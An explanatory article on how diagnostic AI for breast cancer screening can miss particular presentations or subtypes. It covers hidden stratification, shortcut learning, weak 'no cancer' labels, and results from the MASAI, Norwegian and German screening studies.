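# Blind spots in AI cancer diagnosis: how a model misses one form of a cancer, and how outcome data can reinforce the error

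## What does a diagnostic AI learn from, and how are its errors counted?

Diagnostic AI for cancer is software that examines a medical image, such as an X-ray, a scan or a photographed slide of tissue, and estimates how likely it is to show a cancer. Screening sites in Sweden and Germany already use it on mammograms, the breast X-rays that radiologists read for early signs of disease. These systems do well on average, but a model can still have a blind spot, which is a recognisable group of cases that it misses far more often than it misses cancers overall. The group might be cancers that appear as a slight distortion of the tissue instead of a lump.

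Developers build and check new diagnostic models using hospital records of who turned out to have cancer. If a model misses a patient's cancer and the records show it late, or list the patient as healthy, the next model may have the same blind spot. Whether this happens in practice is less settled than whether blind spots exist. Both questions depend on how a model learns and on what counts as an error. Breast screening is the best place to study them, because programmes invite the same women back at regular intervals and track the cancers that appear in between.

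### From labelled images to a decision

Developers usually build these models by supervised training. They collect a large set of past images, each labelled with whether the patient had cancer, and run them through a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. For each image the network returns a score, say between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many rounds the network gives high scores to images that resemble the labelled cancers and low scores to the rest, without anyone having programmed in a description of a tumour.

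*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the training and testing of a model from the German company Vara, which funded the study. The study used 1,193,197 mammography examinations of 453,104 women at eight German screening sites, and radiologists outlined the suspicious regions by hand. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the women from six sites to training, 15% to validation (the data developers use to choose the model's settings) and 15% to a final test. They used the women from the other two sites for an external test, to check that the model had not merely learned patterns specific to the first six.

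To turn the software's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold above which a woman is recalled for more tests. Every woman then falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

| Invented example | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold: recall | 64 | 496 | 560 |
| Score below threshold: no recall | 16 | 9,424 | 9,440 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

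Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 9,424 of 9,920, or 95%. Researchers report the two separately because overall accuracy is misleading when a disease is rare. Software that recalled nobody would be correct for 99.2% of these women but would miss every cancer.

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more examinations. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested Transpara, a commercial system that scores examinations from 1 to 10, on 99,489 past examinations from BreastScreen Norway, the national programme. A threshold of 10 flagged 10.5% of the examinations and caught 79.7% of the 883 cancers. Lowering it to 9 would have caught 53 more cancers but nearly doubled the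 number of flagged examinations, from 10,406 to 20,532. Sixteen cancers were in the one-fifth of examinations that scored 1, so no workable threshold would have caught them.

A sensitivity quoted without its specificity therefore means little. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an analysis of a sample enriched with 1,254 cancers, the software gave 79.9% of the cancers its top score. When the researchers set the cut-off to match the first radiologist's specificity of 97.6%, the software's sensitivity was 68.3%, almost the same as the radiologist's 68.6%.

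To compare models without first settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It has a simpler reading as a probability:

AUC = P(score of a random woman with cancer > score of a random woman without)

Ties count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Leibig and colleagues obtained 0.951 at their two external sites. A model can score about that high and still rank some cancers below every healthy woman. In the invented example, there are 80 × 9,920 = 793,600 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. A model that ranked 76 of the cancers above every healthy woman, and the remaining four below every healthy woman, would put 753,920 pairs in the right order, giving an AUC of exactly 0.95. A model that erred a little on all 80 cancers could have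 the same AUC.

### Why "no cancer" is the weaker label

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which women had cancer. The test or follow-up used to determine this is called the reference standard, and it differs between the two columns of the table.

The evidence behind a "cancer" label is usually solid. A doctor takes a tissue sample, called a biopsy, and a pathologist finds malignant cells under the microscope. Leibig and colleagues labelled an examination positive only on such evidence. Developers can get many more labelled images if they instead use the radiologist's grade of suspicion, on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Those grades are more subjective than pathology, according to *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, and a model trained on them may flag images that a radiologist would grade as suspicious but that show no cancer.

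Doctors won't take tissue from thousands of apparently healthy breasts to confirm "no cancer", so researchers wait to see whether a cancer is diagnosed later. Leibig and colleagues counted a mammogram as normal if the woman came back at least 24 months later and the programme still found no cancer. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* drew its healthy controls from women who had stayed free of the disease for at least two years, and found the cancers diagnosed between screens by linking records. A cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from across a region or country, serves the same purpose.

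So the label means only that nobody found a cancer within the period. It is wrong whenever a tumour grows slowly and the second mammogram misses it for the same reason as the first, and it is unreliable for a woman who moves away or stops attending. Leibig and colleagues left out women with no normal follow-up within four and a half years, and acknowledged that this could exclude women who had their last screen at 69 or dropped out. The asymmetry between the columns can also cause verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some patients, usually those with a positive test, receive the reference standard.

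The choice of which cancers to count matters just as much. The German dataset contained only cancers that screening had detected. Sensitivity there means the share of tumours found by at least one of two radiologists that the model also found, so a tumour that both radiologists had overlooked could not count against the model. Bergan and colleagues also counted cancers that came to light after screening. At the same threshold, the software gave its top score to 89.7% of the cancers detected by screening and 44.6% of the later ones.

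### A screening round with AI in it

The German programme, which screens women aged 50 to 69, shows how the labels come about. Staff take two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, a consensus conference discusses the case. If the conference is still suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through these steps. Out of every 1,000, about 118 went to a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer. The roughly 958 who were not recalled had no further test, so their label depends entirely on what happens later.

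The software scores the images before the radiologists read them, and programmes differ widely in how much they rely on it. In the German study, it tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist judged one of the 1.5% it rated most suspicious to be normal. Among examinations read with the software's support, the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations tagged normal. In Sweden's MASAI trial, as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

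A Spanish trial tested a rule under which no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this rule with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. Under the rule, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Every woman in the trial also had ordinary double reading, so radiologists still checked the low-risk examinations. In routine use, a woman whose cancer scored low would receive a normal result without a radiologist seeing her images.

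If she has a cancer, a doctor may diagnose it after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, which makes it an interval cancer. Bergan and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within 24 months of a negative result, or 6 to 24 months after a recall that had found nothing. Definitions vary between studies, as researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted in a review that the Dutch outlet ICT&health summarised.

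An interval cancer can occur without anyone making a mistake, because dense tissue may have masked it or it may have grown quickly after the screen. To separate these cases from missed cancers, researchers go back to the earlier images. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists sort 429 of them into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives. Estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) suggest that a reader could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers at the previous mammogram. The interval cancer count also leaves out some mistakes. If a reader misses a tumour and it causes no symptoms for two years, it never becomes an interval cancer. The next screen may find it, and it is then counted as a success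 of that round.

### Average performance in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on how screening with AI performs overall comes from the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported screening with Transpara or standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

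| MASAI trial | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and its protocol allowed for an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. Because that range runs from a rate 35% lower to one 18% higher, the trial does not establish that interval cancers fell, although ecancer reported the result as a 12% reduction.

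The gain in sensitivity is firmer (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet after two years the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably due to tumours in the control group that were still undiscovered when follow-up ended, some of which might never have caused harm. If so, the control group's true sensitivity was lower than 73.8%, because women with undiscovered cancers were counted as cancer-free.

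The 80.5% sensitivity is for the software and radiologists together, not the software alone, and at least one radiologist read every examination. The results may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one country, one type of mammography device, one AI system and fairly experienced readers.

The trial's averages show very little about performance on any single form of breast cancer. Suppose that eight of the 80 cancers in the invented table share one presentation, meaning the way a cancer appears in the image, and that the model misses all eight. It then finds 64 of the other 72, or 89%, and the counts in the table stay the same. Researchers use the term hidden stratification when a single label covers such subclasses without identifying them.

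MASAI broke sensitivity down by age, by breast density, and by whether the cancer was invasive or still in situ, meaning confined to the duct or lobule where it began. Gommers and colleagues found the improvement at all ages and densities and in invasive cancer, but not in cancer in situ. If every interval cancer that was not invasive was in situ, the published counts imply that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about 78% with AI and 71% without, and for cancer in situ about 91% and 92%. The trial did not break sensitivity down by how the cancer presented. Even if it had, the numbers would have been small, because a form that makes up a tenth of interval cancers would have accounted for about eight of the 82 in the AI group.

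Average performance can also improve while performance on one group does not. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

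## How can a model miss one form of a cancer and find the rest?

On a mammogram, a cancer may appear as a mass, as calcifications (specks of calcium), as an asymmetry between the breasts or as a slight distortion of the tissue. A network trained only on the label "cancer" gets no information about which of these an image shows. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named this problem "hidden stratification" in medical AI and tested four conditions under which a model might do badly on an unlabelled subclass. The subclass may be rare, often mislabelled or visually subtle, or it may lack a misleading clue that accompanies the other cases.

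Their medical data covered hip fractures, limb X-rays and collapsed lungs, not cancer. But the mechanisms are general, and later work has looked for them in images of the breast, skin and prostate.

### What training rewards

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how far each score is from its label. A common choice is −log p for a cancer that receives the score p, and −log(1 − p) for a healthy image. With natural logarithms, a cancer scored 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11 and a cancer scored 0.02 adds 3.9. The training program averages the loss over all images, and grouping the images by subclass shows what goes into that average:

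L = Σₖ πₖLₖ

Here πₖ is the share of training images that belong to subclass k, and Lₖ is the average loss within it. Suppose that 10% of training images show a cancer and that one presentation makes up 5% of those cancers, so its share is 0.005. Lowering the loss on that presentation by 0.2 lowers the overall average by 0.001. Lowering the loss on all other images by about 0.001 has the same effect.

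Missing a small subclass adds little to the total loss, but this doesn't explain why a network with millions of adjustable numbers couldn't learn both the rare form and the common ones. The other reason is that a network can only give different scores to images it has learned to tell apart. Suppose the network can't distinguish 50 training images, one of which shows a cancer. The total loss on the 50 is lowest when each scores 0.02, the fraction with cancer. A higher score would reduce the loss on the one cancer but raise it by more on the 49 healthy images. To do better, the network needs a feature that separates the cancer from the others. It could memorise that one image, but this would not help with the next patient.

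### Rare subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues began with everyday photographs, where they could control the conditions. The CIFAR-100 collection holds 60,000 small pictures in 20 categories, and each category has five equally common subclasses. They trained a network using only the 20 category labels. They then repeated the training after either removing three-quarters of the pictures in one subclass or giving a quarter of them a random wrong category label.

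| Accuracy | Unaltered data | 75% of the subclass removed | 25% of the subclass mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| All marine mammals | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Mountains | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| All outdoor scenes | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Removing most of the dolphins lowered accuracy by 14 points on dolphins and by 4 points on marine mammals as a whole. Dolphins are a fifth of that category, so their 14-point drop accounts for nearly 3 of the 4 points. If they had been 5% of it, the same drop would have lowered the overall figure by 0.7 of a point.

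The medical example was a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model's sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.911 for cervical fractures (here, fractures through the neck of the thigh bone). At these rates, the model missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

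Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Subtrochanteric fractures, which occur lower down the bone, were even rarer, with 29 cases, yet the model found 95.7% of them. In the photographs, accuracy on the worst subclass could fall more than 30 points below that of its category even when all subclasses were equally common. To check whether this was chance, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass names within each category. The variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the spread came from what the pictures showed.

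### Wrong labels inside a subclass

Adding more images of a subclass helps less if many of them are mislabelled. If the network can't tell a group of diseased images apart and 40% of them are labelled "normal", the loss is lowest when it scores them all about 0.6, instead of close to 1. In the photograph experiment, mislabelling a quarter of the mountains did almost as much damage as removing three-quarters of them. Mislabelling dolphins did much less damage, so the effect evidently depends on the subclass.

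A similar pattern appeared in MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays that radiologists had labelled "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work. A radiologist later reviewed a sample and found that only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative joint disease had been labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. A model trained on the original labels had an AUC of 0.91 for abnormalities overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. Rarity does not explain the gap, because degenerative disease was the most common of the three abnormalities examined. Its subtle signs may also have contributed, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the labels.

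Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant, and noted that missing degenerative disease rarely harms anyone. Cancer labels can be wrong for a more serious reason, which is that radiologists missed the cancer. In screening data, "healthy" means only that nobody found a cancer, so forms that radiologists tend to overlook should be mislabeled as healthy more often than conspicuous ones.

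Correct labels can also be too coarse. Developers often train pathology models on whole slides labeled only as containing cancer or not. A model can then do well on most cases but fail on rare or aggressive variants while its AUC stays high, according to *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology.

### Subtle features

Some abnormalities are easier for a network to learn. Implanted metal made up 11% of the abnormal limb X-rays, and its labels were less accurate than those for fractures, yet the model detected it with an AUC of 0.98. Metal stands out on an X-ray because it is denser than anything else in the image. A fine crack is much fainter, and may become fainter still when developers shrink the images to fit the network. The Adelaide model found all 192 of the moderately displaced hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, a difference of about four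 patients that was still statistically significant.

In mammography, tissue distortion is likely to be a subtle sign of cancer, because there may be no distinct lump to see. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a network on small patches cut from mammograms at Emory University in the United States. The positive patches were regions that radiologists had marked as suspicious, and the negative ones were normal regions matched for size, location and type of patient. The network recognised 92.7% of the 6,142 positive patches in the test set. It recognised 81.0% of the 413 that showed a distortion, compared with 94.9% of those with masses and 93.9% of those with calcifications.

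Those figures mean that it missed 19% of the distortions and about 6% of the other positive patches. After adjustment for breast density, age, race and other findings, the odds of a miss were 2.6 times as high with a distortion as without one. (The paper also gives a risk ratio of only 1.04, which is hard to square with these miss rates.)

Woo and colleagues measured how often the network agreed with radiologists that a region deserved another look. More than nine-tenths of the tested regions had never been biopsied, and only 19 of the patches with distortion came from confirmed cancers. The result is good evidence that distortions are harder for a network to recognise, but weak evidence about how many cancers such a network would miss.

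Which findings are subtle also depends on the model. The Emory network recognised 93.7% of asymmetries, but the system in *Cross-Modal Clinical Knowledge Integration for Mammography Report Generation* (2026), which drafts reports from mammograms, recognised none. The same system found 20.1% of cases of skin thickening and 6.8% of cases in which the nipple was drawn inwards, although its recall was high for some more prominent findings. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) reports that a commercial model for three-dimensional mammograms was weak on calcifications but not on distortions. Developers therefore can't assume that a list of difficult presentations from one system applies to another.

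### Shortcuts

A network can also lower its loss by using a feature that accompanies a disease but is not part of it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026) describes it as reliance on easy features that work on the training data but generalise poorly. If the shortcut is present in most cases of a disease but absent from one subclass, the model will tend to miss that subclass.

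The best-known medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors of an existing model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Disproportionately many of the cases it missed were patients without a drain. The researchers then labelled which test images showed drains and measured the model's performance again.

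| Collapsed lung | With a drain | Without a drain | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Share of flagged images that were correct | 90% | 60% | not given |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so these patients dominated the overall result. They needed the software least, because a doctor had already found and treated the problem. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and the model did worst on the untreated patients, whom an alert could have helped. A hospital that looked only at the AUC of 0.87 would have missed this.

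The drain probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Untreated collapsed lungs are often small, radiologists commonly miss them too, and they were the minority in this dataset. Three of the four conditions were present at once, and such overlap is probably common outside controlled experiments.

Cancer images contain similar clues. A surgical marking on the skin next to a mole, for instance, suggests that a doctor was already concerned about the mole. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists such markings among documented shortcuts. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, describes earlier experiments in which some classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the picture. The classifiers apparently got enough information from rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame.

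*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) traced such clues inside a melanoma model. One component responded to a ruler's scale bar and counted slightly towards melanoma. Others responded to red skin and blue plasters, and counted strongly towards the category "other". A melanoma on reddened skin might therefore get a lower score than the same one on pale skin, although this would need a separate test.

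The evidence from mammograms is more limited. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which networks trained to classify breast masses relied partly on areas outside the breast, such as fat on the chest wall. It does not estimate how many cancers the networks missed as a result.

Differences between scanners can give a model a shortcut that no person would notice. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created one in *SpurBreast*, using MRI scans of real breast cancer patients. In their training and validation data, every image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner, and every image without one came from a 3-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnetic field. One of their networks reached an accuracy of 0.99 in validation but 0.52 on test images without this link, about the same as guessing. It had learned to label every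 1.5-tesla image as a tumour and every 3-tesla image as normal, so it missed every tumour scanned at 3 tesla. Networks trained on ordinary random samples had a test accuracy of 0.77 to 0.82.

Won and colleagues also linked the label to ethnicity, menopausal status and type of surgery. These links did much less harm, and test accuracy stayed between 0.69 and 0.77. A model apparently relies on a shortcut only when it is easier to learn than the disease. Real datasets seldom contain a link as perfect as the one with field strength, but weaker links do occur. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a 2025 study protocol for prostate biopsies, describes how hospitals with different mixes of mild and severe cancer also use different slide scanners. A network can then associate a scanner's colours with a grade of cancer.

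Researchers can estimate how much a model relies on shortcuts, without a designed experiment, by balancing the test set. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same kind of network could identify the scanner model almost perfectly from the X-ray. When the researchers chose patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients in age, sex, symptoms and other traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58.

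Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on the Adelaide hip model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match on. The model still did worse on cervical and subtle fractures, so a model can evidently pass a test for shortcuts and still do poorly on a subclass.

### A chest X-ray model that held up

Hidden subclasses do not always lead to a gap. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, returned to collapsed lungs. They tested a commercial model, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 chest X-ray studies, each labelled by three specialist radiologists. The AUC was 0.981 for a simple collapsed lung and 0.997 for a tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind that pushes the centre of the chest to one side.

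The researchers then repeated the calculation separately for patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the skin, and for those who were not upright during the X-ray. They had decided beforehand that a fall in AUC of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and the model's AUC did not fall by that much in any subgroup.

The main difference from the CXR-14 model was the labels. Developers had trained Annalise CXR to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Training a network to report drains and collapsed lungs separately encourages it to learn features that distinguish the two. AUC fell most in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups without a label in training. Seah and colleagues called this only circumstantial evidence for detailed labelling, because a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. They did not test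 the effect directly by training a version without the additional labels.

The study has other limitations. The test images came from the same population as the training images, the corresponding author worked for the vendor, and only 49 patients had a tension pneumothorax. AUC can also miss differences in sensitivity. In the Adelaide hip data, the subclasses differed significantly from the overall result in sensitivity at the chosen threshold but not in AUC, so a limit of 0.05 on the AUC would probably not have caught the problem. Still, the results make a fall as large as the one in CXR-14, from 0.94 to 0.77, very unlikely for this model on this population.

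Detailed labels can only help with subclasses that someone has named. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, grouped images automatically and found groups with poor model performance that breakdowns by age or sex had not revealed. In one group of 738 skin lesions, a cancer classifier was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so almost all the errors must have been false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies.

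### An invented blind spot

A worked example with round numbers makes it easier to follow what happens to missed cancers afterwards. The figures are invented and do not describe any real system. Suppose that one presentation makes up 5% of breast cancers, and that a model finds 40% of the cancers with this presentation and 92% of the rest. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the results are:

| Invented example | Cancers | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
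|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare presentation | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All other presentations | 950 | 874 | 76 | 92% |
| Total | 1,000 | 894 | 106 | 89.4% |

Overall sensitivity is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 92% = 89.4%. That is only 2.6 percentage points below the 92% the model would reach if it found the rare presentation as often as the others. Even if it missed all 50 of the rare cancers, its overall sensitivity would be 87.4%. The model misses 30 of those 50, so a woman with the rare presentation is more likely than not to have her cancer missed. Those 30 make up 28% of the 106 cancers the model misses overall.

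## Which cancers have current systems been found to miss?

Commercial systems that read mammograms also find some forms of breast cancer less often than others, although the gaps are usually smaller than in the invented example. Researchers have only recently begun to describe these gaps. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies that tested software on a total of 447,676 screening examinations. Only three described the cancers that the software missed, and one of those included just seven missed cancers.

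The clearest sign of a blind spot is a cancer that radiologists saw on a mammogram the software gave a low score. A missed cancer doesn't show a blind spot on its own, because some cancers aren't visible on a mammogram.

### Faint presentations in Norway

A large test in Norway allows a comparison of presentations. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran version 2.8 of Vara's software on images that ten centres took between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers. The researchers calculated how many of these cancers were in examinations that the software would have tagged normal at different settings.

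| Share of examinations tagged normal | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

Radiologists had found every cancer in the middle column, so a programme would miss these cancers if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. At the 70% setting, the programme's sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to about 75%. The interval cancers would not add to this fall, because the programme had not found them at screening.

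Hovda and colleagues also reported how most of the invasive cancers looked. The next table rearranges their counts to show how often the software gave a low score to cancers with each appearance. A spiculated mass has spikes radiating from its edge. The last column uses the software's second score, which picks out the most suspicious 3% of examinations.

| Invasive cancers found at screening | Number | In the lowest 70% | Outside the top 3% |
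|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 160 | 7 (4.4%) | 35 (22%) |
| Asymmetry | 709 | 29 (4.1%) | 195 (28%) |
| Mass without spikes or calcifications | 819 | 26 (3.2%) | 240 (29%) |
| Spiculated mass | 2,021 | 18 (0.9%) | 245 (12%) |
| Mass with calcifications | 373 | 2 (0.5%) | 24 (6%) |
| Calcifications alone | 516 | 1 (0.2%) | 63 (12%) |
| All with a recorded presentation | 4,598 | 83 (1.8%) | 802 (17%) |

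Distortions and asymmetries were more than twice as likely as the average cancer to be in the lowest 70%, but the software still placed over 95% of them above that group. The figure for distortions also depends on only seven cancers. The differences in the last column are more reliable because the counts are larger. There, 22% to 29% of the three fainter presentations fell outside the top 3%, compared with 6% to 12% of the others.

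Of the 107 cancers with scores in the lowest 70%, 12 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists, who had read the images independently. Those 12 are good evidence of a weakness in the model. Another 40 were borderline for the radiologists too, with one judging the examination normal and the other calling it probably benign.

The software also placed 344 interval cancers in its top 3%, including 226 that both radiologists had scored as normal. The scores alone cannot show how many of the 625 low-scoring interval cancers were visible at the time.

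### Hormone receptors and triple-negative cancers

Pathologists also classify breast cancers by proteins that influence their growth. Hormone-receptor-positive cancers respond to oestrogen or progesterone, and many grow slowly. HER2-positive cancers make too much HER2, a protein that promotes growth. Triple-negative cancers lack both hormone receptors and don't make excess HER2, and they tend to be aggressive. A mammogram doesn't show these proteins, but the types often look different on it.

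*How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers in 1,082 women. Commercial software missed 14% of the cancers, and its miss rate was highest for hormone-receptor-positive ones. Sung Eun Song, who worked on the study, explained that these cancers often look subtle. HER2-positive cancers, by contrast, often have calcifications, and triple-negative ones tend to form a more obvious lump. The software was also more likely to miss cancers that were small, low-grade, in dense tissue or in an unusual part of the breast.

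Radiologists who reviewed the missed cancers judged 62% of them (about 95) actionable, meaning the images showed enough to justify further tests. The other 38% are weaker evidence against the software, since a radiologist might reasonably have missed them too. RSNA names neither the product nor the threshold, so the 14% is hard to compare with figures from other studies.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study that followed 15,356 women screened at six sites between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the result from the AI software, Transpara 1.7.3. The software acted as a third reader, and every examination it scored 10 went to the consensus conference.

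The software and the two radiologists together found 115 cancers. The software found 102 and the radiologists found 105, so each caught some that the other missed. The researchers also estimated what an average single radiologist would have found.

| Cancers in the German study | Number | Found by software | Found by average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative | 59 | 53 (90%) | 40 (68%) |
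| All other invasive cancers | 40 | 35 (88%) | 36 (90%) |
| Triple-negative only | 12 | 8 (67%) | 10 (83%) |
| Invasive lobular | 14 | 13 (93%) | 7 (50%) |
| Distortion, no calcifications | 36 | 33 (92%) | 24 (67%) |
| Density only | 35 | 29 (83%) | 28 (80%) |
| Invasive, up to 10 mm | 39 | 36 (92%) | 28 (72%) |

Here the software did best relative to radiologists on the slow-growing hormone-receptor-positive cancers. It missed four of the 12 triple-negative cancers. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to triple-negative cancers runs from 35% to 90%, and the difference from the average radiologist could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63).

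Eight of the 13 missed cancers had a score of 9, just below the cut-off, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught them. Of the other five, one was an in situ cancer with a score of 2, and one was in the left breast of a woman whose score of 10 came from a spot in her right breast. The remaining three were fast-growing triple-negative cancers with scores of 2, 6 and 7. They appeared as plain densities, with no calcifications or distortion, but at least one radiologist had flagged each of them.

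The Norwegian data show the same pattern in many more cancers. Among invasive cancers found at screening, Vara's software left 67 of 250 triple-negative cancers (27%) outside its top 3%, compared with 563 of 3,109 luminal A cancers (18%), the most common hormone-receptor-positive type. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The software placed 2.8% of the triple-negative cancers and 1.9% of the luminal A cancers in its lowest 70%.

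Part of the apparent conflict with the Korean result comes from confusing how often each subtype is missed with how many of the missed cancers belong to it. Luminal A cancers made up 58 of the 76 low-scoring Norwegian cancers of known type because they are so common. A radiologist checking what the software has missed will therefore mostly find hormone-receptor-positive cancers, even if any given triple-negative cancer is more likely to be missed.

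That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the Korean researchers did compare rates. They may have tested a different product, they studied a different population of women, and they counted a cancer as found only if the software marked the right place. Nobody has run the systems on the same cancers to see which of these differences matters.

### Small cancers

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for cancers on which software and people disagreed. They ran Lunit Insight MMG, a South Korean product, on 1,829 examinations from European hospitals that 39 radiologists had already read in earlier studies. Following the vendor's advice, they treated a score above 10% as suspicious. They ended up with 15 cancers that the software had missed although at least one radiologist had flagged them, and 11 that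 it had caught although at least one radiologist had not.

The cancers that the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed (p = 0.0014). Fourteen radiologists described how each cancer looked, and reported calcifications in 18% of their readings of the software's misses and 27% of those of the human misses, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.396). They also agreed poorly with one another about what the images showed. With only 26 cancers, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference in how the cancers looked. The team included someone from ScreenPoint, which makes the rival product Transpara.

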